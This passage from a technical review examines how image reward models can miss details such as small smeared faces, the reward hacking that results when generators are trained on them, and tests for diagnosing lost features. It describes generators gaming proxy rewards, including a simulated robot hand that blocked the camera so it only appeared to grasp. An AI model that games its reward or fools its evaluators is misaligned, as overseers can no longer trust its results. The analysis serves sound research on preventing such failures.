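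Heatmaps showed which parts of the images affected the distance. CLIP's heatmaps concentrated on a few main objects, such as the eyes and lips in a portrait. Stein and colleagues suspect this is because captions rarely describe texture or fine detail. The masked autoencoder's heatmaps spread widely over textures and shapes, often with less weight on the main object. CLIP may therefore be the better choice for portraits but have less of an advantage for images of a street full of people.

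Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested individual pictures, and people rated how natural each one looked. The study turned the eyes and mouth upside down in 140 portraits. This looks grotesque when the face is upright but is hard to notice when the whole picture is upside down, an effect called the Thatcher illusion. Another 288 pairs showed computer-drawn scenes with wrong shadows, reflections or lighting.

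Fukiage compared the ratings with the prediction errors of 25 image and video generators. The method added noise to a picture and measured how badly the generator predicted the noise or the clean picture. A larger error for the altered version than for the original meant, in effect, that the altered version was less plausible under the generator. The method required no training on the ratings.

| | Faces | Lighting |
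|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with people, all 25 generators | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Median of the five best generators | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Median of the five best encoders | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The encoders included CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. Fukiage's comparison favoured them by using whichever layer agreed best with people. It also put them at a disadvantage, because the encoder score was only the distance between the two pictures' features, which measures how much a picture changed but not whether it got worse. A reward model trained on the same features could learn which changes make a picture worse.

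Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose VAE code has only four numbers per position, reached a correlation of 0.83 on the faces. Its prediction error depends on the picture only through the code, so the code must carry information that distinguishes normal faces from malformed ones. TokBench didn't test for this. Generators that worked directly on pixels weren't necessarily better, and one family, trained only on ImageNet, reached 0.58 at most. But the faces were portraits that filled most of the picture, so the Stable Diffusion result doesn't carry over to a face 24 pixels across.

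Agreement was poor for reflections in the wrong colour, because people objected strongly to slight mismatches in hue while the generators' errors hardly rose. Fukiage suggests that the generators treat an impossible reflection as a modest difference in colour. As in the street example, the change barely affects the training loss but matters a lot to people. Encoders did relatively well on reflections, and overall the two approaches picked up partly different things.

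Fukiage acknowledges that a study of ready-made models can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effects of size, design and training data. The same is true of every comparison of reward models above. DiT-Reward and HPSv3 come closest to a fair test because they use the same comparisons and have roughly 8 and 7 billion parameters respectively, but their backbones were trained on different images and tasks.

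None of the studies here has compared reconstruction and contrastive encoders on human preferences under matched conditions. Such an experiment would train two encoders of the same design, size and code length on the same images, one to reconstruct pixels and the other with a contrastive loss. Researchers would then freeze both encoders, fit identical reward models to the same human comparisons, and report accuracy separately for ordinary pairs and for pairs that differ only in a detail such as a small face or a line of text. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza ran something close to this for reading handwriting, and the reconstruction encoder did better.

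## Reward hacking through features the reward model cannot see

A reward model that misses small faces may lose only a point or two of accuracy on a test set, because few test pairs depend on them. The harm can be much larger once engineers train a generator on the model's scores, since training changes the pictures that the generator produces, while the test pictures stay fixed. If intact and smeared faces get the same score, training does nothing to correct a change that damages faces. Training can also reinforce such a change if it improves something else that raises the score.

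### A reward that depends on one of two features

Suppose a picture has two qualities, a and b, and its utility is √a + √b, so improving a quality adds less utility the better it already is. The generator has limited capacity to divide between the two, so a + b can be at most 2. The reward is √a because the reward model's input contains no information about b.

This reward could be very accurate on a test set. If the test pictures vary slightly and independently around a = 1 and b = 1, and the variation in a is five times as large as in b, the arcsine formula used earlier for accuracy ceilings gives an accuracy of 94 percent.

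Now suppose a generator starts at a = 1 and b = 1, which is the best possible division. Training on the reward moves capacity from b to a:

| a | b | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.93 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The reward rises from 1 to 1.41 while utility falls from 2 to 1.41. The last step in the table accounts for 64 percent of the loss in utility. Stopping at a = 1.5 would capture more than half of the possible gain in reward with 12 percent of the possible loss in utility.

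The result also depends on where the generator starts, because the same incomplete reward can harm a good generator and help a weak one. A weak generator with a = 0.4 and b = 0.4 has a utility of 1.26. Even if training ends with its entire capacity in a, utility rises to 1.41.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this problem for any number of attributes. In their model, a state of the world s has L attributes, and utility U(s) is continuous and rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also rises with each attribute, so once the resources run out, improving one attribute means giving up some of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A machine maximises a proxy for utility that omits at least one attribute. The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute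 it includes.

Their first theorem states that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum. This is why b ends at 0 in the two-feature example.

The second theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. It requires that for every utility level u, the set

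{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, meaning that it contains its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in another. If this condition holds, then for any level u and any incomplete proxy, optimisation eventually pushes utility to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

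Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows why that proviso matters with an example in which total utility is happiness plus beauty and the machine maximises only happiness. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2, because beauty can't go below zero. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a floor, although optimising a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

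Both objections apply to pictures. A face can't get worse than ruined, so the theorem's unlimited loss describes the street example poorly. The first theorem is more relevant, but it assumes that the attributes compete. A generator might be able to improve its colours without using capacity it needs for faces. The reward would then give it no reason to make faces worse, though it still wouldn't protect them from accidental damage.

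### Neglect and drift

If a reward model cannot see the condition of a face, faces can deteriorate without lowering the score. This failure might be called neglect. It differs from drift, in which the score responds too strongly to a visible feature, such as saturated colour, and the generator produces more and more of it. A missing feature can also cause drift, because visible features that stand in for it receive too much weight.

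*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), draws a similar distinction. It attributes reward hacking to optimising against a compressed version of what people want. Some surface traits survive the compression, and training amplifies them. In other cases, good and bad outputs receive the same score, so training does not favour the good ones.

New comparisons can correct drift, as they would correct the weight on brightness in the earlier example, but they can't restore a feature that is missing from the reward model's input.

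### Malformed objects under four different rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards to compare what went wrong. The rewards included HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. They also trained on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

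How the images drifted depended on the reward. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated images and made the generator worse at including what the prompt asked for. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes built around the requested objects, with lower scores for aesthetics and human preference. But malformed objects appeared under all four reward setups, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

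To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with an intact picture and a malformed one made from the same prompt, and checked which scored higher. They used some of the scores below, such as MANIQA and ImageReward, only in this test, not to train the generator. MANIQA is a network that rates image quality, UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that scores pictures, and ArtifactReward is the team's own remedy. Accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

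| Score | Intact picture higher | Tie | Malformed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score Predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

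HPSv2's result is within the range expected from guessing. ORM and Grounding DINO scored most pairs as ties, which is consistent with insensitivity to the malformations. MANIQA scored the malformed picture higher more often than chance would explain, so training a generator on its scores might encourage such flaws.

None of these scores takes an autoencoder's code as input, so reconstruction training is not the only cause of this blind spot. Finding malformed objects after optimisation therefore doesn't show that an encoder discarded them.

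ArtifactReward shows that a feature can be available but unused. It scores a picture by the probability that an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic flaws. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording of the question but didn't change the model's weights, so its image features must already have contained enough information to recognise many of the flaws. If any of those 200 pictures were also in the test pairs, the result of 0.80 on those pairs would overstate how well the method works on new flaws.

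Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 on a test scored by GPT-4o, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The larger model's realism score rose from 0.47 to 0.66.

The same test suggests that the starting point matters in practice too. The 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro began with a realism score of 0.36 and improved under every reward, even without ArtifactReward. The 7-billion-parameter version began at 0.55. Its score fell to 0.47 under HPSv2 and 0.52 under Grounding DINO, but rose slightly under ORM and the combined reward. Two generators are too few to establish a pattern, but the results resemble the difference between the poor and good starting points in the two-feature example.

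### DiT-Reward and HPSv3 under the same optimisation

DiT-Reward and HPSv3 learned from the same comparisons and predict human choices about equally well, but DiT-Reward starts from a VAE's code and HPSv3 from pixels. Yang and colleagues used each to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, which generates a group of pictures for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Two pictures that differ only in a feature that doesn't affect the reward get the same score, so Flow-GRPO doesn't favour one over the other.

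GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash scored the generator's pictures from 1 to 10 every 60 training steps. Averaged over the 18 checkpoints, GPT-5 gave 7.41 to the generator trained with DiT-Reward and 7.18 to the one trained with HPSv3. The untrained generator scored 7.29, so by GPT-5's scores, training with HPSv3 made the pictures slightly worse on average. Gemini-3-Flash gave the two trained generators 7.02 and 6.61, respectively, and the untrained generator 6.53.

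Visible reward hacking appeared around step 1,020 in both runs. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, and invented details accumulated. HPSv3 also increased saturation and contrast, and sometimes produced implausible colours and shapes. DiT-Reward preserved the overall structure better but could produce muted colours, faces that didn't belong in the picture and weaker matches to the prompt. DiT-Reward's own score kept rising after the AI judges' scores had peaked.

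These differences show that models with similar accuracy can behave differently under optimisation. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the backbones' designs and earlier training.

The DiT-Reward failures are weak evidence that a VAE hides important details, because the reward model scored the generator's own codes, which contained everything in the finished pictures. Some detail could have been missing during training, when DiT-Reward learned from pictures that the VAE had encoded from pixels, so the model might never have learned how much that detail mattered. The unwanted faces are consistent with a reward that responds more to the presence of a face than to its condition, as in the earlier example of a generator that adds passers-by. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

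### When the human comparisons are at fault

Reward hacking can also start with what people see when they compare outputs. In early work on the method of Christiano and colleagues (2017), a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. People judging the clips could not tell how far away the hand was. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A better encoder would not have helped, because people were favouring the wrong behaviour in their comparisons.

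In other cases, people can see everything they need but respond to something other than what the researchers asked about. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs removed most differences in image quality. People still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge fidelity and quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

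The same bias appeared in reward models. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how strongly each correlated with the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and another preference model, MPS (0.49). Attractiveness wasn't among the five most strongly correlated attributes for plain CLIP, which several of these models started from. This suggests the bias came from the human comparisons.

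Optimising an image for a reward model's score can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate network's estimate of attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The images drifted towards a feature that the reward model detects well, so keeping more facial detail in the representation would not prevent the drift and might make it worse.

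Part of this preference may be genuine, since some people want attractive faces in their pictures. The preference is clearly a mistake when the prompt asks for the opposite or when the score is supposed to measure image quality. For prompts that don't mention attractiveness, Mannering and colleagues tried subtracting its estimated effect from the score. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction requires someone to identify the bias first.

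### Combining rewards and limiting change

Averaging several reward models helps if they miss different features. In the two-feature example, adding any reward that responds to b would move the best division back towards the middle. But if none of the rewards responds to malformed objects, their average won't either. Hong and colleagues' combination of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO gave steadier results than either alone, but malformed objects still appeared.

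Another common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting generator:

objective = average reward − β × KL(trained generator, starting generator)

A larger β keeps the generator closer to where it began, which in the two-feature example could stop training before most of the harm occurs. But β is hard to choose. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO. Without a penalty, its score rose from 21.70 to 22.82. With one, the score reached only 21.84, and they still found degraded visual quality. Yang and colleagues also used a penalty, but it didn't prevent the hacking near step 1,020.

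The KL penalty may also protect small features poorly. Each step of a diffusion generator draws from a bell curve, and the KL between two bell curves of the same width is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. The penalty sums these squared distances over the whole code, so a change confined to a small face adds little to it, for much the same reason that such a change adds little to an autoencoder's reconstruction loss.

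### Checklists and detectors

Ban and colleagues added explicit checks to a preference reward. A language model turned each of 10,000 prompts into yes-or-no questions about what the picture should contain, and a vision-language model answered them for every generated picture. For prompts that had to be followed strictly, there were also questions about unwanted additions.

Gemini-3.5-flash judged each trained generator against its untrained version. With the paper's own preference reward alone, the best checkpoint of FLUX.2-dev had a win rate of 50.7 percent, barely better than no training. Adding the checklists raised this to 64.2 percent. On Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, even the preference reward plus a reward for correct text gave a win rate of only 26.6 percent, and adding the checklists raised that to 55.3 percent.

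The team then examined 205 failures from the better FLUX.2-dev model, found that unrequested garbled text and photographic images where the prompt had asked for another style were recurring problems, and built detectors for both. Adding the detectors' scores to the reward gave a win rate of 52.6 percent, while cancelling any positive preference reward when a flaw was detected gave 63.5 percent. Under the second rule, the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors.

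The detectors didn't improve the overall win rate, which was 64.2 percent without them. But the two versions of the generator failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights raised the win rate to 66.0 percent. In blind comparisons by people on the Arena leaderboard, which the team's employer runs, the combined model was rated 1,202 and the original 1,133. These results are a good reason to check several properties separately, but a detector can protect only against failures that someone has noticed.

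### Updating the reward during training

Ibarz and colleagues showed the value of new comparisons in Atari games. They froze reward models from successful training runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true game score collapsed. When comparisons continued throughout training, the reward model could learn to penalise a new exploit once the agent started using it, and the team found no persistent reward hacking. These reward models learned from raw pixels, so a frozen autoencoder did not cause the failures.

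New comparisons can help even with an unseen feature if a visible one reveals its value. In the two-feature example, a generator that uses all its capacity has b = 2 − a. People would start choosing pictures with lower values of a once b became too low, so the reward model could learn that a = 1 is best without receiving b. This stops working if b can fall while a stays the same.

Mao and colleagues update the reward without new human comparisons. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains the reward model to distinguish the generator's pictures from a set of reference pictures while the generator learns to raise its reward. With PickScore as the starting reward, they retrain part of the reward model whenever the generator's pictures outscore the references. The final PickScore was almost the same as with Flow-GRPO, 22.78 against 22.82, but human evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality in 70 percent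 of comparisons. Image quality was still worse than before training, so some of PickScore's bias remained.

Replacing PickScore with features from DINOv2 brought broader improvements. The DINOv2 encoder stays frozen, and a small network on top learns to recognise reference pictures from a summary of the whole image and from randomly chosen patches. Scoring patches separately gives a small face more influence than it would have in a single average over the picture, much as matching patches helped ST-DIM encode small objects in Atari games.

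Evaluators preferred this version's aesthetics to the untrained generator's in 72.4 percent of comparisons, and its image quality to that of ordinary PickScore training in 93.5 percent. Mao and colleagues also compared it with training on a fixed reward, which measured similarity to the references in DINO's features. The updated reward won 66.3 percent of comparisons on quality, so the benefit didn't come from DINO's features alone. Text accuracy also rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward didn't check text directly.

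The reference pictures came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the reward measures resemblance to Qwen-Image's output, which can include mistakes. The reward would still not penalise a flaw that DINOv2's features don't capture.

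## Tests for preference-relevant information lost in a latent code

A reward model can fail to penalize smeared faces because the latent code lacks the information or because the model doesn't use it. Five tests help distinguish these causes. Two of them, probing the code and searching for different images with matching codes, are published methods. The other three, which use reconstructions, edited pairs and raw crops, apply published methods to latent codes and human preferences.

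### Information that a model can use

The data-processing inequality concerns all the information in a code, including information that no practical reward model could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that counts only what a particular kind of model can extract. In one of its examples, an encrypted message contains in principle as much information as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can learn almost nothing from it.

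Let V be a set of models, such as all linear probes, and let f[x](y) be the probability that model f gives to outcome y after receiving x. Then

H(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

usable information = H(Y | nothing) − H(Y | X)

Usable information is how much receiving X lowers the loss of the best model in V. If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon information.

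For a reward model, X is a pair of codes and Y is the choice people made. Without the codes, the best prediction is 50 percent, for a log loss of 0.693 nats. If a reward model averages a loss of 0.600 nats on new comparisons, models of its kind can get at least about 0.093 nats (0.13 bits) of information about the choice from the codes, on average per comparison.

Changing V, the set of allowed probes, distinguishes a feature that is hard to read from one that is absent. Suppose two numbers in the code are each +1 or −1 at random, and the face is intact whenever they are equal. No weighted sum of the two numbers predicts the face's condition, so a linear probe recovers no usable information. A probe that can multiply them recovers one full bit. If the face had no effect on the code, no probe could recover anything about it.

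Designers can try increasingly flexible probes. A feature that only the flexible probes recover is present but hard to read. If every probe fails, the feature is probably absent, although a still more flexible probe might have found it. Flexible probes also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the probe family V and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

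Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase with processing, as it did between the early and later layers of DiT-Reward's frozen generator.

### Using preferences in the alignment measure

R², the share of variance that a regression explains, is a special case of usable information, apart from a scaling factor. It also offers a way to apply Balestriero and LeCun's alignment measure to preferences before anyone trains an encoder. They used object classes as labels. If each image instead has one number as its label, with an average of zero, their formula reduces to

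alignment(k) = R² using the k strongest directions / R² using all directions

The label could be an image's utility, estimated by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to images that people have compared many times. In the example with brightness, colour balance and a face, a two-number code keeps 17% of the variance in utility, so alignment(2) is 0.17.

Most preference datasets have too few comparisons per image to estimate each image's utility. Designers could instead use the differences between two images along each principal direction to predict the choice between them, coded as +1 or −1. The directions should still come from the whole image collection, because the autoencoder learns from the whole collection.

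This check has a serious weakness for ordinary photographs. A linear regression on pixels can't detect a smeared face that might appear anywhere in the picture, so even the R² for all directions could be close to zero, which would make the ratio meaningless. The check is better suited to aligned portraits or images from a robot's fixed camera.

### Reconstructing the pictures and asking again

The simplest test of a trained autoencoder uses pairs in which people clearly prefer one item. One group of new judges compares the originals again, and another compares the reconstructions. The first group's choices show how often new judges normally agree with the original ones. If the second group disagrees with the original choices significantly more often than the first, the encoder and decoder together have lost something people care about.

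If people prefer the same picture before and after reconstruction, the two pictures' codes must differ in some way related to that preference, because the reconstructions depend on the originals only through their codes. However, the codes may not differ in what they record about the face. If bright pictures tend to have intact faces, a strong decoder that has learned this could draw a good face in the brighter picture without any information about the original face. It could also generate good faces in both reconstructions, and people might still choose the same picture for its lighting. Pairs that differ only in the face avoid both problems.

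A preference that disappears is harder to interpret because, as with a low score on TokBench, the decoder may be at fault.

Contrastive encoders have no decoder, so this test requires training one on the frozen features, as Allakhverdov and colleagues did for SigLIP. They scaled the feature vector at each position to length 1, which discards any information in its length. They also trained the decoder on squared error, which gives small faces little weight, so it may not have learned to draw them even if SigLIP's features encoded them. For this test, the training loss should give faces more weight.

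Their decoder can also show how changing the features changes the picture. They collected features for pictures before and after swapping the red and blue channels, then found the single rotation that best converted one set into the other. Applying this rotation to a new picture's features and decoding the result produced the colour swap. A similar experiment with intact and smeared faces could show whether the features represent the damage consistently, though smearing may not correspond to a simple rotation.

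### Probing for a named feature

To probe for face quality, designers label pictures by whether the faces are intact or smeared, then train a probe to predict the label from the frozen code. SIRL's feature prediction error comes from this kind of test. A high score on new pictures suggests that the code contains the feature, but a flexible probe may have learned something else.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for memorisation by probes of language models. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising which word had which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

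| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one but much better at memorising. An equivalent control for faces would give each scene a random label and test the probe on new pictures of the same scenes.

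Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 percent on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test had indicated the opposite. A representation that identifies each word or scene contains what a probe needs to learn the control task's random labels, yet the task assumes that the representation contains no information about them.

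Even a selective probe needs a reference point. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor, which is the score that simple information about the input already allows, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the full input:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to a well-known network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe had identified the colours of the discs from the network's internal state with 74 percent accuracy. But predicting each disc's colour from who placed it, ignoring later flips, was 80 percent accurate, so the probe's score was no evidence that the network tracked flips. Another probe, which labelled discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, reached 99 percent, compared with a floor of 81 percent.

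For the street pictures, the floor might come from the prompt and a tiny thumbnail, and the ceiling from a good classifier on full-resolution faces. If the floor is 60 percent and the ceiling is 95 percent, a probe that scores 74 percent recovers 40 percent of the available range. The ceiling may fall for smaller faces because their pixels show less detail. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, but the share recovered rose slightly, from 78 to 82 percent. The new data contained less information, and the network extracted about the same share of it as before.

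### When training could have captured the feature

If every probe fails, the training data may not have contained the feature, or keeping it may have done too little to reduce the encoder's training loss. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) calls a feature reachable if some training signal can identify it, and admitted if a probe can recover it from the trained code.

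Vakalis trained models to predict a sequence of observations in which a hidden coefficient controlled how strongly each value depended on the one before. No single frame revealed the coefficient, but a regression on products of successive frames recovered it with an R² of 0.81. Probes of the models' internal states recovered the coefficient no better than they would have with shuffled labels, although control probes for other information worked well. Using the coefficient would have lowered the training loss by only about 0.3 percent.

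Vakalis then added an output trained to predict the coefficient, keeping the model type, data and number of training steps the same. A probe of one trained model recovered the coefficient with an R² of 0.78. In another run the model memorised the training examples, and the coefficient could be recovered only after Vakalis increased the weight on the new output tenfold. The original models could evidently have represented the coefficient, but their training objective did not reward them for doing so.

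This was an exploratory experiment in one artificial environment, and the models had to accumulate the coefficient over time, whereas a face is visible in a single picture. But the incentives are similar. Any autoencoder trained on photographs of faces could learn to encode them, yet smearing the one in the street picture adds only 0.000044 to the loss. Designers can investigate the cause by training a second encoder of the same size with an extra output for face quality. If a probe can then recover face quality from the new code, the code had room for the feature and the original training gave it too little weight.

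Vakalis also shows that a probe can fail even when some information is present. In another experiment, a source of information about a hidden parameter slightly improved a model's predictions at every setting, but a linear probe could not recover the parameter from that source.

### Editing one feature at a time

In one test, designers make two versions of a picture that differ in one feature, then measure how much the code and the reward change and which version people choose. Suppose the versions differ only in whether a face is intact, and 90 percent of people choose the intact face. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a utility gap of 2.2. If the reward gap is only 0.1, the reward model predicts that 52 percent will choose it.

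Comparing the three measurements helps to identify the fault:

| Code | Reward | People's choices | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Clear preference | The feature is absent from the code |
| Different | Same | Clear preference | The feature is hard to read or unused |
| Different | Changes too much or in the wrong direction | Any | The feature has the wrong weight |

A small difference in the code still counts if it is consistent. To judge its size, designers can compare it with the effect of a harmless edit with the same squared pixel error, such as a slight change in brightness. They also need to process the intact version with the same editing software, or traces left by the software may change the code. Hong and colleagues used 202 pairs of intact and malformed pictures, which are less controlled because the two pictures in a pair could differ in other ways.

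*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino et al., 2017) describes the closest published method. If J is the matrix of derivatives of a model's output with respect to the pixels, a small change δ to the picture moves the output by about Jδ. Berardino and colleagues calculated which change of a given size would move the output most and which would move it least, then measured how large each had to be for people to detect it. If a model matches human vision, people should find the first change easy to notice and the second hard.

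Three models trained to predict people's ratings of distorted images all did well on new images from the same collection, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86. The model with the lowest correlation, a 12-parameter model of early vision, predicted people's sensitivity to new distortions far better than the model with the highest, a network with 436,908 parameters.

### Adding raw crops to the reward model

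The tests so far don't show how much a missing feature matters for ordinary preference data. One way to measure this is to train two reward models on the same comparisons. Both receive the latent codes, and one also receives features from high-resolution crops of the original pictures, such as crops of faces. If the crops improve predictions on new pairs, they supply something that the other model couldn't get from the codes alone.

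This applies the method that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed for language models:

gain = performance(code and crops) − performance(code and zeros)

The zeros fill the space that the crop features would occupy. With negative log-likelihood as the performance measure, the gain estimates the usable information that the crops add to the code. Comparing a crop-only model with a code-only model could miss this added information. The crop-only model might do worse overall because it lacks the composition, even if the crops contain the one detail missing from the code.

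The crops may also help only because their features are easier to read. A useful control is to run the same crops from the reconstructions through the same network. These crops can't add information to the code, so any gain from them must come from making the code's information easier to use. If crops from the originals help more, the extra gain suggests that the autoencoder lost detail, though a weak decoder could have the same effect.

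If adding the crops makes no difference, the network that processes them may miss the feature too, or very few pairs may depend on it. Garg found a related problem when the gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on new data. The largest possible gain had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the network still captured about 95 percent of it, and the smaller gain did not mean that its representation had become worse.

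Individual pairs can suggest what the code is missing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases, which is negative when a model would have done better by ignoring the input. If adding crops raises the predicted probability of people's actual choice from 50 to 90 percent, the crops contribute 0.85 bits for that pair. Designers could look at the pairs with the highest values.

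### Searching for losses that nobody has named

To find lost features that nobody anticipated, researchers can search for images that a model treats as the same but people don't.

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, used this idea to compare squared error with structural similarity, a measure based on local patterns in an image. They added noise to a photograph, then adjusted its pixels to produce the versions with the highest and lowest structural similarity they could find at the same squared error. They then reversed the roles of the two measures. In one example, two images had the same squared error, equivalent to a typical error of 32 out of 255 brightness levels, but one looked very good and the other had lost many important structures.

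Five people saw 200 such pairs twice each and chose the better image. When the initial noise was weak, they did no better than chance. With moderate or strong noise, they agreed much more about pairs with equal squared error than about pairs with equal structural similarity, which was evidence against squared error. Wang and Simoncelli point out that the search can get stuck before it finds the most revealing images, so failing to find a visible difference is not conclusive, though finding one is.

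Designers could test a latent code by adjusting two images so that they share the same code but receive different quality scores from a separate, pixel-based reward model. If people clearly prefer one of the images, the code has lost information that affects their preference.

When a code is much shorter than the image, some different images must have matching codes. An encoder that turns 786,432 pixel values into 16,384 numbers must leave at least 770,048 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels has almost no effect on the code. Most of these changes may be patterns of noise that people can't see or that real pictures never contain, so the search is for the ones that people care about.

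In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated images without using a second model. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. They called the result a model metamer, after the metamers of colour vision, which are physically different lights that look identical. They accepted a metamer only if its activity matched the natural image's far more closely than activity matched between random pairs of images, and if the network put the metamer and the natural image in the same category.

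People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised fewer metamers from the later stages of all ten standard image-recognition networks tested, and did little better than guessing at the last stages. Many of these images looked like noise. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training on categories was not the only cause. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

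Autoencoders would probably do better on a recognition test, since a decoder can rebuild a recognisable picture from the code. But this test is too lenient for a reward model. People can recognise a street even when a face in it is smeared, so judges should be asked which picture they prefer.

Synthetic images can also expose oddities that never affect ordinary pictures. Searching an existing collection avoids this. Ma et al., in *Group MAD Competition*, selected the most revealing pairs from 94,880 distorted images to compare 16 quality measures. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applies the same idea to image classifiers, using unlabelled photographs. Designers could search generated pictures for pairs with similar codes but very different scores from a model that takes pixels as input. Like the search for CLIP-blind pairs, this would find only differences that the pixel-based model detects.

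In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) alter a picture in several directions and use each person's answers to find how large a change must be before that person notices it. If a latent code loses only changes smaller than this, the loss should rarely matter to a reward model. But the directions come from a neural network, so the method can't explore every possible change.

### The smeared face in numbers

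Suppose a team makes pairs of street images that differ only in whether a face is intact. In new judgements, people favour the intact face 90 percent of the time when they see the originals, but only 70 percent of the time when they see the reconstructions. The utility gap implied by the Bradley-Terry model therefore falls from 2.2 to 0.85, about 39 percent of its original size.

To have a 90 percent chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the team needs roughly this many independent judgements in each group:

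n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.7, n is about 80. For a smaller fall, from 0.9 to 0.85, n is about 910. Several judgements of the same pair aren't fully independent, so the team should use many different pairs.

The test would need far more judgements if it used ordinary pairs. If the face decides only 2 percent of them, losing all information about it would lower agreement from 90 to 89.2 percent, and the team would need about 31,000 judgements per group to detect the change.

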